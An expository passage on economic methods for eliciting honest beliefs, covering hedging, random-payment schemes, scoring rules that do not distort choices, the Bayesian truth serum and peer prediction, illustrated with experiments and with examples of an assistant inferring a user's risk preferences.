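Economists often pay people both for how a decision turns out and for how accurately they predict the outcome. People can then hedge by stating a false belief that pays off if the decision goes badly. They can also change the decision itself to earn more from the belief question. Both make it harder to infer people's values from their choices and stated beliefs.

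### Hedging in a simple game

Suppose two players each choose A or B without talking. Each earns $10 if their choices match, and another $10 for correctly guessing the other's choice. One player thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will choose A. If this player chooses A and honestly guesses A, they have a 60% chance of earning $20 and otherwise earn nothing, so they earn $12 on average. If they choose A but guess B, they earn $10 for certain, either for matching if the other player chooses A or for guessing correctly if the other player chooses B.

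A player who cares only about average earnings will be honest. A player whose satisfaction grows with the square root of the money gets 0.6 × √20 ≈ 2.7 from honesty and √10 ≈ 3.2 from hedging. This player hedges whenever their belief is between 50% and about 71%. An observer who took the guess at face value would think the player chose A while expecting B, and might conclude that the player didn't want to match.

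In *Belief elicitation in experiments*, Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010) use a game like this to explain the problem. They also point out that hedging can distort the choice, because people who can insure themselves by reporting a false belief may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

Their remedy is to pay for either the choice or the guess, picked at random afterwards, and to double both payments so that average earnings stay the same. In the example, the honest player then has a 60% chance of winning $20. The hedger has a 60% chance if the choice counts and a 40% chance if the guess counts, or 50% overall. Hedging therefore lowers the chance of winning and no longer guarantees a payment.

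### Testing whether people hedge

Blanco and colleagues first tested for hedging in a typical economics experiment, with 60 students in London. A first mover could cooperate or end the game, giving each player 10 points. If the first mover cooperated, the second mover chose between 14 points each and taking 17 and leaving the first mover 7. Every student made a decision in both roles and guessed how many of nine other students would cooperate as second movers. The quadratic scoring rule awarded up to 15 points for the guess.

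A first mover who thinks the second mover will cooperate with probability p expects 14p + 7(1 − p) points from cooperating. This is at least 10 when p is at least 3/7. A cautious first mover could cooperate and then deliberately guess too low, so that the guess would pay well if few people cooperated.

The researchers paid half the students for both tasks, which let them hedge, and the other half for one task chosen at random. They found no sign of hedging. Sixteen of the 30 students who could hedge cooperated as first movers, as did 17 of the 30 who couldn't. The cooperators' average guesses were nearly identical, at 6.13 and 6.18 out of nine. In a questionnaire afterwards, no student mentioned hedging. An earlier version of the paper, *Belief Elicitation in Experiments* (Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues, 2008), also reports a test that presented the problem as a financial investment, where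 hedging should come naturally. Nobody seemed to hedge in that test either.

But the students had little to gain from hedging, which paid off only for a narrow range of beliefs at ordinary levels of risk aversion. Blanco and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in Copenhagen that made hedging as obvious as they could. Two players each chose X or Y and earned points for their choices only if the choices differed, with 16 points going to the player who chose X and 14 to the player who chose Y. Players also guessed the other's choice and rated their confidence in five steps. A fully confident guess paid 15 points if it was right and nothing if it was wrong.

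In this game, a player who chooses X and confidently guesses X gets 15 or 16 points whatever happens. Of the 40 students paid for both tasks, 13 (33%) showed the hedging pattern of confidently guessing that the other player would make the same choice as they had, compared with 12 (16%) of the 74 paid for one task at random. The difference is on the border of statistical significance. The questionnaires give stronger evidence, because 15 of the 40 explained the chance to hedge, compared with two of the 74.

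Some students understood hedging but chose not to hedge. A few said they preferred to gamble. Others expected most people to choose X and guess X, so they chose Y and confidently guessed X, hoping for 14 + 15 = 29 points. These students reported their beliefs honestly, but the payment for guesses had changed what they believed about other players, and therefore what they chose. Looking only for hedgers would miss this effect.

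In another version of the game, Blanco and colleagues added a safe answer to the guessing task. Hedging almost disappeared, even though it paid better than the safe answer. People may stop looking for ways to reduce risk once they find an easy one. Hedging therefore can't be predicted only from how much people could gain by it, because they also have to notice the opportunity.

### Higher payments, stakes and bets

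Armantier and Treich measured how much people distort probabilities they could in principle calculate. They recruited 301 current and former students in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, where the researchers could afford large payments. Participants considered 30 events involving two ten-sided dice, such as rolling a number from 1 to 25 out of 100. For each event, they chose from a list of payments based on the quadratic scoring rule, and their choice implied a probability.

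In the basic version, the top payment was 4,000 CFA francs, or about $9. Other versions changed one thing at a time:

- One multiplied the payments by ten, which made the top payment slightly higher than an average month's starting salary for a graduate.
- One used the same large payments hypothetically and paid everyone a flat fee.
- Two gave participants a bonus if the event happened, worth half or twice the basic top payment.
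- Two let participants bet up to 2,000 francs on the event, at returns of two or four times the bet.

Armantier and Treich fitted a curve to the reports in each version. The table shows the reports that these curves imply for the simplest dice events.

| Version | Report for a 15% chance | Report for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Basic payments | 23% | 74% |
| Payments ten times larger | 40% | 61% |
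| Hypothetical payments | 18% | 78% |
| Smaller bonus if the event happens | 25% | 69% |
| Larger bonus if the event happens | 26% | 64% |
| Bets pay double | 30% | 69% |
| Bets pay four times the amount | 27% | 64% |

Raising the payments made the reports much less accurate. This is what we would expect if people become more cautious, relative to the size of the gamble, as the sums grow. The hypothetical payments produced the least biased reports but also the noisiest, with a typical random error of about 13 percentage points, compared with 11 under the basic payments and 10 under the large ones. People offered hypothetical payments also put the probabilities of events in the wrong order more often. Hypothetical payments might still suit an assistant that asks many questions, because random errors tend to cancel out over many answers and a consistent bias doesn't.

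The bonuses lowered reports of likely events, as the theory predicts for people with a stake in the event. With the larger bonus, a belief of 80% becomes a report of 64%. If a user who was undecided about a gamble gave that report, an assistant would estimate L at 1.8 instead of 4.

The theory predicts that if people bet only part of their money when bets pay double, they should all report 50%, whatever they believe. They should use the bet to adjust how much risk they take, and the report only to move money between the two outcomes at the best available rate. The bet fixes that rate, so the report doesn't depend on the belief. In the experiment, reports varied less with the true probability than under the basic payments, but they still rose with it. People also bet on unlikely events and held money back on very likely ones. For both bonuses and bets, the theory predicted the direction of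 the distortion better than its size.

Other difficulties, such as having to calculate a probability, can distort reports about as much as a bonus. Under the basic payments, the fitted report for an 80% chance fell from 74% to 68% when participants had to work out probabilities from the sum of two dice. The smaller bonus lowered it from 74% to 69%.

Armantier and Treich's incentives differed greatly from those in Blanco and colleagues' London experiment, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Their participants had a bonus or a bet on every event they judged, and the sums were large by local standards. People outside the laboratory may face even stronger incentives. Armantier and Treich point out that someone's stake in the stock market, a natural disaster or their own industry is usually much larger than any reward for a forecast.

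### Paying for one task at random

Paying for one task at random is now the standard answer to hedging. Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2018) proved in *Incentives in Experiments* that this is essentially the only incentive-compatible way to pay people for several tasks if the researcher assumes only that people never choose a gamble when another is at least as good in every case and better in some. As with the list of choices in probability matching, a false answer makes people worse off if that question is the one paid, and no better off if another is.

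Paying people for every choice can distort their choices even without a belief question. In an example from Ohio State University, a person chooses repeatedly between a safe treasury bill and a risky stock. Someone who dislikes risk might choose the stock every time, because several different stocks together can be fairly safe. If only one choice is paid, the other stocks don't protect them.

Some people nevertheless hedge when only one task counts. In Copenhagen, four of the 74 students paid this way apparently understood the rule but still guessed against their own choice, because they wanted to be right in at least one task. This guaranteed them a 50% chance of payment. A student who thought the other player was 60% likely to choose Y could have had a 60% chance of payment by choosing X and guessing Y, but only if that estimate was right. Someone who distrusts their own estimate may prefer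 the known 50%. Blanco and colleagues suggest that this aversion to unknown odds explains the behaviour, though they didn't measure the aversion separately.

*Validated RIS* (Calford and Chakraborty, 2025) tested random payment more broadly, with 1,003 people online. Participants first made a series of choices, knowing that at most one would determine their payment. They then learned whether the payment would come from that series or from one final question, which repeated an earlier one. If the final answer was certain to count, the researchers used it as a benchmark for that person's earlier answer.

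Random payment changed the distribution of answers in two of the four decisions tested. In a well-known test of rationality, one question offered $5 for certain or an 80% chance of $7. Another offered a 25% chance of $5 or a 20% chance of $7, which are the same options with each chance of winning cut to a quarter. According to standard theory, people should choose the $5 option in both questions or the $7 option in both. Under random payment, 59% did. When Calford and Chakraborty instead used answers to the second question that were certain to count, 69% did. A researcher using only random payment would therefore have overstated how inconsistent people are.

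These were choices between lotteries, so the results don't show how often random payment distorts a choice followed by a belief question. Random payment is probably still the best method in a laboratory. But an assistant usually can't use it fully, because it controls only the reward for the forecast and not the consequences of the choice. It can decide by lottery whether to reward a traveller's forecast, but it can't undo the effects of a missed connection.

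### Changing the choice to make the question easier

Random payment also doesn't help when the belief question depends on the choice. Suppose a quiz question has four possible answers. A student thinks A has a 40% chance of being right, B 35% and C 25%, and knows that D is wrong. A right answer wins $10. The researcher then asks how likely the student's answer is to be right, and rewards accuracy with a $20 prize under the binarized scoring rule. Only one of the two tasks, picked at random, counts.

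If the student answers A and honestly reports 40%, they expect $4 if the quiz counts. If the belief question counts, they have a 76% chance of winning the $20 prize, which is worth $15.20. The average is $9.60. If they answer D and report 0%, they earn nothing if the quiz counts and are certain to win $20 if the belief question counts, for an average of $10. The student therefore does better by deliberately giving a wrong answer. They aren't reducing risk, and their report is honest, but the researcher doesn't learn which answer they thought was right.

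In this example, the student would have no reason to do this if both prizes were $10. A small belief prize can therefore help, though it also gives people less reason to answer carefully. In *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, Pęski and Stewart (2026) looked for questions whose answers researchers can pay for without changing the choice, while still giving people a strict incentive to be truthful.

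Probability matching solves the quiz problem. Someone who honestly reports q wins the prize with probability (1 + q²)/2, which is 58% for the student who answers A and 50% for the student who answers D. A student gains little from being certain that an answer is wrong, because all they can do with that knowledge is take whatever lottery comes up. The belief payment now rises with the chance of being right, so the best answer for the quiz is also the best answer for the belief payment.

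Pęski and Stewart generalise this idea. Let u(a, θ) be what a person earns from choosing a when the truth is θ. A researcher can safely ask what the person expects the following quantity to be:

X(a, θ) = u(a, θ) + d(θ).

The extra term d can depend on the truth but not on the choice, so it adds the same amount to the person's expectation whatever they choose. Probability matching therefore pays best for the choice with the highest expected earnings. The researcher can also rescale the question, for example by asking about the chance of a right answer instead of the expected winnings. Pęski and Stewart call such questions "aligned" with the decision. They proved that no other questions can be paid for without distortion in multiple-choice problems.

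One aligned question is how much more the person would expect to earn from the best possible choice than from their own. Another is what score they expect on a test with several questions. But the question of how likely they are to score above a cutoff is not aligned. Pęski and Stewart show this with a test that repeats one four-option question four times. A student can guarantee one point by giving a different answer each time, and then truthfully report that they are certain to score above zero. If their best guess has a 40% chance of being right, repeating it would earn 1.6 points on average instead of one, but would leave a 60% chance of scoring zero.

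The same problem can arise when an assistant asks users how confident they are in a decision. Suppose a gamble wins $1 with probability 0.6, and otherwise brings a loss that hurts the user as much as losing $4. The gamble is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 4 = −1 dollar to them, so they should decline it. The assistant asks how likely their decision is to turn out right, and rewards the answer by probability matching with a $20 prize. Accepting has a 60% chance of turning out right, which gives a 68% chance of the prize, while declining has a 40% chance, which gives a 58% chance of the prize. Accepting therefore adds $2 in expected prize money, which outweighs the $1 the gamble costs them. The assistant sees them accept and report an honest belief of 60%, and wrongly concludes that a loss hurts them at most 1.5 times as much as a gain pleases them.

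The assistant can avoid this by asking how likely the gamble is to succeed, in the same words whether the user accepts or declines. The expected prize money then doesn't depend on the decision. For this kind of question, the assistant doesn't need to know the user's values, whereas the general method requires it to know what every choice would earn. But even when the user declines the gamble, the assistant needs to see whether it would have succeeded.

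The asker could also reveal the belief question only after the person has chosen. Pęski and Stewart doubt that this works when people face several choices and questions, since people will learn to expect the questions. Delaying the question also weakens what the asker can honestly promise. If the payments reward distorting the decision, an asker who tells people that honesty pays, as Danz and colleagues did, can't truthfully add that they should treat the decision and the question separately.

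### Asking about the options not chosen

Chen, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *How to Ask for Belief Statistics Without Distortion?*, found a way to pay for answers to questions that aren't aligned. Under their counterfactual scoring rule, the asker asks the same question about every option, including those the person didn't choose, and scores all the answers.

They illustrate it with the choice between payment per correct answer and a tournament, as in Niederle and Vesterlund's study of competition. Suppose a student is sure to come last in the tournament and earn nothing. With payment per answer, they have a 50% chance of earning at least $5. The researcher asks how likely they are to earn at least $5 under the option they choose, and rewards accuracy with an $8 prize. A student who enters the tournament can report 0% and be certain to win the prize. A student who chooses payment per answer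 has to report 50%, which gives a 75% chance of winning it. The belief question therefore makes the tournament $2 more attractive. This might not sway the student in the example, but it would sway someone who found the two options nearly equal.

Under the counterfactual scoring rule, the researcher asks for the chance of earning at least $5 with payment per answer and also for the chance in the tournament. The payment depends on the sum of the squared errors in both answers:

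score = −(r₁ − Y₁)² − (r₂ − Y₂)².

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two reports. Y₁ is 1 if the student earned, or would have earned, at least $5 with payment per answer, and 0 otherwise. Y₂ is the same for the tournament. The student does best when each report equals their belief. The choice between the options doesn't appear in the score, so the student has no reason to change that choice.

This takes one question per option, which would be tedious with 50 options. Chen and colleagues suggest several shortcuts. If there are few possible states of the world, the researcher can ask for the probability of each state instead. If the answers for some options follow from the answers for others, the researcher can ask about fewer options. If some distortion is acceptable, the researcher can also group similar options.

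The larger obstacle for an assistant is again that it often can't see what would have happened if the user had chosen differently. Experimenters in a laboratory have every student's test score and can calculate what the tournament would have paid. A travel assistant could check only whether the other flight arrived late, and a question about the delay would measure only part of the belief behind the user's choice. Chen and colleagues' results are mathematical, so we also don't yet know how well people answer questions about choices they didn't make.

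### Whether stated beliefs explain choices

An honest belief helps to reveal someone's values only if the person acted on it. In the London experiment, 50 of the 60 students made the first-mover choice that would maximise their average earnings given their stated belief, including 27 of the 30 who could hedge and 23 of the 30 who couldn't. This difference is small enough to be chance, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if hedging made beliefs and choices inconsistent. In the group that could hedge, the three students whose choices didn't fit had all refused to cooperate, although their stated beliefs were fairly optimistic. They may have disliked risk or the thought of being exploited, so the mismatch could itself be evidence about their values.

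The fit between stated beliefs and choices can be much worse in more complicated games. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) found that players failed to choose the best response to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games. Armantier and Treich suggest that stakes and hedging may explain some of these failures. But Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker thought hedging was unimportant in their data, and Blanco and colleagues' direct test in an ordinary experiment supports that view. More likely, people don't always work out a belief before they choose, and they think about the game differently once someone asks them for one.

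Researchers could instead infer beliefs from a person's moves, but Nyarko and Schotter (2002) found that beliefs estimated from past play could differ substantially from the ones people stated. Stated beliefs can also match a person's choices without being honest, because someone who refused to cooperate may claim that others would have refused too, to make the choice look less selfish. An older experiment by Offerman, Sonnemans and Schram tested for this by comparing players' stated beliefs with those of spectators, who had no choice to justify, and found no significant difference.

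Asking for beliefs can also change later choices. The evidence that Blanco and colleagues review is mixed, but the effects seem more common when people are paid for their answers. In experiments on contributions to a shared fund, Gächter and Renner (2010) found that paid questions changed contributions, while unpaid questions had no significant effect. Payment also made the stated beliefs less noisy, so the researcher had to choose between better answers and less interference. Rutström and Wilcox (2009) likewise found that paid questions affected how people played a repeated game. Pęski and Stewart think this may be due more to how the questions made people think than to an incentive to distort their choices, in which case even a perfectly designed payment wouldn't prevent it.

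An assistant should therefore treat both choices and stated beliefs as uncertain evidence. Suppose it considers it equally likely that a loss hurts a user twice or six times as much as a gain pleases them. The user declines a gamble that they say has an 80% chance of success. If people always acted on their stated beliefs, the refusal would rule out the lower figure, since a user with L = 2 would accept. If one choice in six doesn't fit the stated belief, as in London, the refusal makes the higher figure five times as likely as the lower one, a probability of 83%. A second refusal would raise that to 96%, but only if a mismatch between choice and belief on one gamble didn't make a mismatch on the other more likely. A user who always overstates their chances, or who never thinks about the odds before choosing, would mislead the assistant more with each answer.

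## Theory and experiments on beliefs that nobody can check

The payments described so far depend on comparing a report with what happened. That comparison is impossible for an unverifiable belief, meaning a belief about something whose truth the asker will never observe. For example, if a user turns down a job and the assistant asks whether they think it would have made them happy, nobody will ever find out whether it would have.

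When nobody can check an answer, the asker can still compare it with other people's answers. The obvious method, paying people for agreeing with each other, gives anyone with an unusual opinion a reason to hide it. Several cleverer methods rely on the fact that a person's own opinion is evidence about what others think. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) describes a 1977 experiment in which students who were willing to walk around campus wearing a "Repent" sign expected more of their fellow students to be willing than unwilling students did.

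One example illustrates all the methods. Suppose hundreds of users have visited the same company and turned down a job there, and the assistant asks each of them whether they would have been happy in the job. The company is equally likely to be a good or a bad employer. Of the people who visit a good employer, 85% think they would have been happy there, compared with 45% at a bad one. Everyone knows these figures, but nobody knows which kind of company this is.

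A user who liked the company thinks there is a 0.85/(0.85 + 0.45) = 65% chance that it is a good employer. They therefore expect 0.65 × 85% + 0.35 × 45% = 71% of the other users to have liked it too. By the same reasoning, a user who disliked it expects 54% of the others to have liked it. If the assistant pays users for agreeing with each other, the user who disliked the company should lie and say "yes", because they expect that to be the more common answer.

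### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, pays for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. It goes like this:

1. Each user answers yes or no.
2. Each user predicts what percentage of users will give each answer.
3. The assistant takes the geometric mean of the predictions for each answer, which is an average based on multiplying instead of adding.
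4. Each answer earns the logarithm of its actual share divided by its average predicted share.

If the company is a good employer, 85% of users say yes, but the average prediction is only 68%. Everyone who said yes scores ln(0.85/0.68) = 0.22 points. Only 15% say no, against an average prediction of 31%, so everyone who said no scores ln(0.15/0.31) = −0.73. The average predictions are geometric means, so they don't have to add up to 100%. The table shows the scores for both kinds of employer and the average score each user should expect.

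| Answer | Score if the employer is good | Score if the employer is bad | Expected by a user who liked it | Expected by a user who disliked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.22 | −0.30 | 0.04 | −0.19 |
| No | −0.73 | 0.38 | −0.34 | 0.15 |

Users do best by being honest whether they liked or disliked the company, even though those who disliked it think they are in the minority. A user who liked it expects 71% of the others to say "yes", but knows that users who disliked it will predict only 54%. The average prediction must therefore be below 71%, so this user expects "yes" to be more common than predicted. Users who disliked the company can reason the same way about "no".

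The full version also pays people for accurate predictions. The asker doesn't need to know any of the figures in the example, but the theory assumes that respondents all start with the same view of the population and update it correctly from their own opinion, so that everyone with the same opinion makes the same prediction. It also assumes that the group is large enough that no single answer changes the totals.

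The truth serum makes honesty the best answer only if each respondent expects the others to be honest, so it doesn't contradict Healy's doubts about paying for beliefs that nobody can verify.

### Peer prediction

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004), the source of the figures in the job example, describes a method in which the assistant infers a prediction from each user's answer instead of asking for one. It treats a "yes" as a forecast that a randomly chosen other user has a 71% chance of saying yes, and a "no" as a forecast of 54%. It then uses a proper scoring rule to pay the user according to how well the forecast matches the other user's answer.

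Suppose the assistant pays $8 times the quadratic score. A user who disliked the company expects to earn $6.01 if they say so and $5.76 if they claim to have liked it. Lying lowers their expected payment by $8 times the squared difference between the two forecasts, or about 25 cents.

Respondents don't have to calculate anything, but the asker has to know how common each opinion is at each kind of company. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating this from past ratings. If tastes differ systematically, as they do between fans of action films and fans of comedies, the asker also has to model each type of person.

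Miller and colleagues propose larger payments to outweigh conflicts of interest. If a user who disliked the company would gain $2 from saying yes, the assistant has to raise the $8 to about $65, and an honest answer then earns about $49 on average before any fixed fee. A finite payment is enough here, as it is for any short list of answers.

The larger problem is that users can earn more by all giving the same answer. If everyone says yes, the assistant scores each of them for a 71% forecast that came true. With the $8 payment, they each earn $7.33, which is more than any honest user expects. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, point out that this is typical of peer prediction. Honesty is an equilibrium, which means nobody gains by lying if the others are honest, but it usually isn't the equilibrium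 that pays best.

### Bayesian markets and choice matching

*Bayesian markets to elicit private information* (Baillon, 2017) replaced the predictions with a simple bet. In the job example, the assistant offers an asset worth $1 for every percentage point of users who say yes. Users who say yes may buy it, and users who say no may sell it. The assistant draws a random price between $0 and $100 and asks each user whether they want to trade at that price. It sells to the buyers only if most sellers want to trade, and it buys from the sellers only if most buyers want to trade.

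If everyone is honest, users who liked the company think the asset is worth $71, and those who disliked it think it is worth $54. Both groups want to trade at any price in between. The price lands in that range about 18% of the time, so an honest user earns about $1.55 on average. A user who liked the company but says no can only sell. They would want more than $71, but no honest buyer would pay that, so they earn nothing.

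If everyone says yes, there are no sellers and nobody earns anything, so respondents have much less reason to all give the same answer than under peer prediction. The asker also doesn't need to know the figures in advance, and respondents don't have to state a percentage.

Baillon's market needs a yes-or-no question and at least four people. It also relies on respondents starting from a common view of the population, although it can work if their views differ somewhat. The market can fail if people who give the same answer have very different information. For instance, an expert who says yes may expect a much lower share of yes answers than a beginner who says yes.

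In choice matching, which Cvitanić and colleagues introduced in 2019, users answer the question and also do a second task, such as predicting how many others will say yes. A user's pay depends partly on their own score on the second task and partly on the average score of the other users who chose the same answer. Each part might count for half.

A user who liked the company thinks 71% is the best prediction and expects other honest users who liked it to agree. Users who disliked it will predict 54%, which this user considers a mistake, so the user wants to be in the group that said yes. Choice matching doesn't require everyone to start from the same view, and the asker can explain it without a formula. But it assumes that people would do the second task the same way if they share an opinion and differently if they don't. It also relies on the other users being honest.

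### Invented brands and awkward admissions

Weaver and Prelec tested the truth serum by asking people which brands, historical figures, scientific terms and other items they recognised. A third of the items were invented, so anyone who claimed to recognise one was lying, careless or mistaken. The researchers told the truth-serum groups that the scoring rewarded honesty, without explaining the formula. Some participants were also offered extra money for each item they claimed to recognise.

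In a laboratory experiment, 133 people earned 10 cents for each item they said they recognised, and in an online experiment, 117 students earned 25 cents per item. The table shows the share of items that people said they recognised.

| Payment | Invented items, laboratory | Real items, laboratory | Invented items, online | Real items, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truth serum | 20% | 58% | 24% | 58% |
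| No truth serum, paid per claim | 42% | 71% | 55% | 77% |
| Truth serum | 14% | 57% | 13% | 54% |
| Truth serum, paid per claim | 14% | 57% | 16% | 56% |

The truth serum almost completely removed the effect of paying people to exaggerate. People in the truth-serum group spent nearly a minute longer on the laboratory questionnaire, so some of the improvement probably came from answering more carefully. A few apparently honest errors remained. For example, more than half of the online truth-serum group claimed to know the invented grammatical term "interjunction", presumably because it resembles "interjection".

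The truth serum also worked much better than an oath. In an experiment where all 70 people earned 15 cents for each item they claimed to know, those who had signed a promise to tell the truth claimed to know 52% of the invented items, compared with 21% for those paid with the truth serum.

These results don't show whether people responded to the payments or to the researchers' promise that honesty pays. Another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments suggests that the promise matters a lot. They asked 114 people to vote on whether everyone in their group should give $4 to an American arts agency. Support was 44% when the vote was binding and 76% when it was hypothetical. Adding the truth serum to the hypothetical vote lowered support to 47%. Yet votes in favour earned an average score of 0.35 in that group and votes against earned −0.10, so the payments rewarded the answer that people were giving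 less often.

However, people can learn to answer honestly from the payments alone. Weaver and Prelec gave 27 people the recognition survey with no explanation and no request to be honest, and showed them the payments for both answers after each item. These people claimed to know fewer invented items as the survey went on. By the last quarter, they did at least as well as people who had been told that honest answers score higher. But their payments came from the scores of an earlier group that was already mostly honest, so they didn't have to wonder what the others would do.

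An earlier test used more sensitive questions. Researchers emailed 5,964 academic psychologists in the United States an anonymous survey about ten questionable research practices, and 2,155 responded. The researchers promised one group a larger donation to a charity of each respondent's choice if the respondent's answers scored as more truthful under the truth serum. The other group's donations didn't depend on their answers.

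With the truth serum, 35% of psychologists admitted to presenting an unexpected finding as one they had predicted, compared with 27% without it. Admissions of stopping data collection early because they had the result they wanted rose from 15.6% to 22.5%. Admissions of falsifying data rose from 0.6% to 1.7%, but this difference could easily be chance. The truth serum had little effect on admissions of practices that psychologists considered easy to defend, which fits the idea that it reduced false denials. Nobody knows the true rates, so the researchers had to assume that more admissions meant more honesty. This seems reasonable because few people would confess to misconduct they hadn't committed.

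### Players who agreed on a useless answer

The results for peer prediction are much less encouraging. Gao, Mao and colleagues tested it in 2014 with nearly 2,000 American online workers in *Trick or Treat*. Each player secretly received a sweet from one of two houses. One house gave M&M's 20% of the time and gummy bears otherwise, while the other gave M&M's 70% of the time. Players then told a clown which sweet they had received, and the clown paid them according to how their claim compared with other players' claims. The instructions made clear that players could claim either sweet. Groups of three or four played 20 or 30 rounds, and players could see each other's earlier claims.

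In the first version, players could expect 91 cents a round if everyone was honest, but each got $1.50 if everyone claimed M&M's. By the end, everyone was claiming M&M's in about 46% of the games, and at most about 5% had settled on honesty. In the second version, players earned $1.50 for agreeing on either sweet. In 36% of these games, everyone ended up claiming gummy bears, the more common sweet, even though players might have found it harder to choose one without talking.

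Gao and colleagues then tried to make coordination less attractive. In one version with four players, unanimous claims paid only 15 cents each, while universal honesty paid 50 cents on average. This nearly ended coordination on a single answer, but no game settled on honesty. Theorists have suggested making honesty the better-paying equilibrium, but that was not enough here. Many players seemed to choose more or less at random under the more complicated payment rules.

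When players instead earned a flat 90 cents per round and played alone, about two thirds told the truth throughout. They had nothing to gain by lying, as with the unpaid questions in other experiments. But the comparison shows that a payment meant to encourage honesty can make people think strategically when they would otherwise have told the truth. Danz and colleagues found something similar when they showed students the numbers behind the binarized scoring rule.

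Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may work better when an honest answer takes effort. *Peer prediction markets to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2024) provides some support for this. In the paper's market, people decide whether to obtain costly information before they trade on how many others will answer yes. The first experiment found that the market motivated people to obtain the information.

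### One user's beliefs

These methods seem a poor fit for most of what an assistant needs to learn about a single user. They need several people to answer the same question, but hardly anyone else has considered the same job with the same salary, commute and family circumstances. The assistant can widen the question to include everyone who has visited the company, but each user's answer is then less useful for predicting the others'.

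This matters because a user has a reason to be honest only if their opinion affects what they expect others to say. In the job example, the two possible opinions led to forecasts about 18 percentage points apart. Suppose a user dislikes the company only because they hate open-plan offices, and this opinion moves their forecast by only 2 points. Under peer prediction with the $8 payment, a lie costs them K × 0.02², or about a third of a cent. To outweigh a $2 interest in the decision, K would have to exceed $5,000. The payment gives the weakest incentive for the most personal beliefs, which the assistant also can't learn from anyone else.

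A stake that many users share is even more dangerous. If they all want a more cautious assistant, each will expect the others to distort their answers too, so the argument for honesty no longer holds. Weaver and Prelec's laboratory data show how this could happen. They calculated truth-serum scores for a group that had been paid 10 cents for each item they claimed to know, without the truth serum. In that group, claiming to know an invented item would have scored 0.23 on average, compared with 0.08 for admitting ignorance.

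Beliefs are also matters of degree, but several of the methods allow only a yes or a no. *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) studies what happens when people have finer information and say yes if it is above some cut-off. Cut-offs that look honest in the simpler theory may no longer be stable. For example, suppose users are paid for agreeing with each other. They privately rate the company from 0 to 10, the average rating is 5, and everyone with a rating above 7 says yes. A user at exactly 7 expects most others to be closer to the average and so to say no. This user should then say no too, and so should users slightly above 7. The cut-off keeps rising until nobody says yes.

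Language models may help with answers that don't fit into a few categories. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. The method rewards answers according to how well models' answers predict one another, so nobody needs to know which are correct, and it favours honest, informative answers over deceptive ones.

An assistant could score users' written answers in a similar way, using a language model to estimate how much one user's description of the company helps to predict another's and paying the first user accordingly. But users might then earn the most by mentioning what everyone notices, such as the free lunches. Waggoner and Chen, in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, discuss the success of the ESP Game, in which two strangers earn points for giving an image the same label. Strangers can easily agree that a picture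 shows a dog, but they are much less likely to agree on why a particular person turned down a job.

Simulated users wouldn't solve this either. A language model can generate any number of opinions about the company, but it can't draw on private impressions that the user hasn't shared. If those impressions don't help predict the model's output, comparing the user's answers with the model's gives the user no reason to reveal them.

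### Asking about something that can be checked

An assistant can sometimes avoid these problems by asking about a related event. Baillon and Xu suggest this for a call centre that wants to know whether its customers are satisfied. The manager lets customers bet on whether the employee they spoke to has a higher or lower satisfaction rating than another employee chosen at random. If the ratings already exist, other customers can't change the result by lying now.

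In the job example, users could bet on whether the company has a better or worse staff rating than another randomly chosen company. Someone who liked the company would think a better rating nearly twice as likely as a worse one, and someone who disliked it would think a worse rating nearly four times as likely. This works only if the ratings are reasonably honest and the user's impression is more informative about this company than about companies in general.

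The checkable event doesn't have to reveal the whole truth. In *Elicitability*, Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues (2023) consider a regulator who asks a drug company what fraction of patients a drug helps. The regulator learns very little about that fraction by testing the drug on one patient. But it can use the quadratic score to pay the company more the closer its report is to the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. The company then does best by reporting the average fraction it expects. With two tests, the regulator can also find out how uncertain the company is. But no finite number of tests lets it elicit the fraction the company considers most likely.

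An assistant could likewise ask what share of a company's employees are happy, and pay the user based on how one randomly chosen employee answers. The table lists some possible replacements for unverifiable beliefs.

| Belief that nobody can check | Event to ask about instead | What the replacement misses |
|---|---|---|
| The user would have been happy in the job | A randomly chosen employee is happy there | How the user's tastes differ from the employee's |
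| The user would have made a connection they gave up | The first flight reaches the gate at least 40 minutes before the second leaves | How quickly the user would have crossed the airport |
| A cheaper builder would have done a worse job | The builder's next customer complains | Differences between the two projects |
| A pension will still be enough in 30 years | The fund grows by at least 4% next year | Everything that happens afterwards |

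The flight question probably works best, because the arrival time accounts for most of the uncertainty. The pension question is much weaker, since someone can expect a bad year and still be confident about the next 30.

To get back to the original belief, the assistant has to know how the two are related. Suppose it asks whether the person who took the job will still be there in a year. The user thinks this has a 90% chance of happening if the job is one they would have liked, and a 50% chance if it isn't. With belief p that they would have liked it, an honest user reports

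r = 0.9p + 0.5(1 − p).

A report of 74% then means p is 60%. If the user actually thinks the second figure is 60% instead of 50%, the same report means p is 47%. The incentive to report truthfully is also weaker. To shift the inferred p by 10 points, the user has to shift the report by only 4 points, which costs about 1.3 cents with the $8 payment, compared with 8 cents if the assistant could check the original belief directly.

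Checkable questions are least useful when a belief depends on the user's own tastes. A user may turn down a job because they are sure they would hate the long hours, even though they know that most employees love the company. If the assistant asks how likely a randomly chosen employee is to be happy, this user will honestly report a high chance. An assistant that treats this as the user's own chance of happiness will conclude that they turned down a job they expected to enjoy, and may greatly overestimate their fear of change.

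## Surveys and forecasts whose answers can change a decision

In most of the laboratory experiments, participants had no stake in how anyone used their answers. People who answer a government survey about cleaning up a river often do, since the government may act on the results and tax them to pay for it. These surveys mostly ask what people want instead of what they believe, but respondents may be tempted to shade their answers to influence the decision, much as an assistant's users may be. Officials' forecasts and surveys about political facts come closer to asking for beliefs, but researchers rarely know what the people answering really think.

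### When an answer can affect policy

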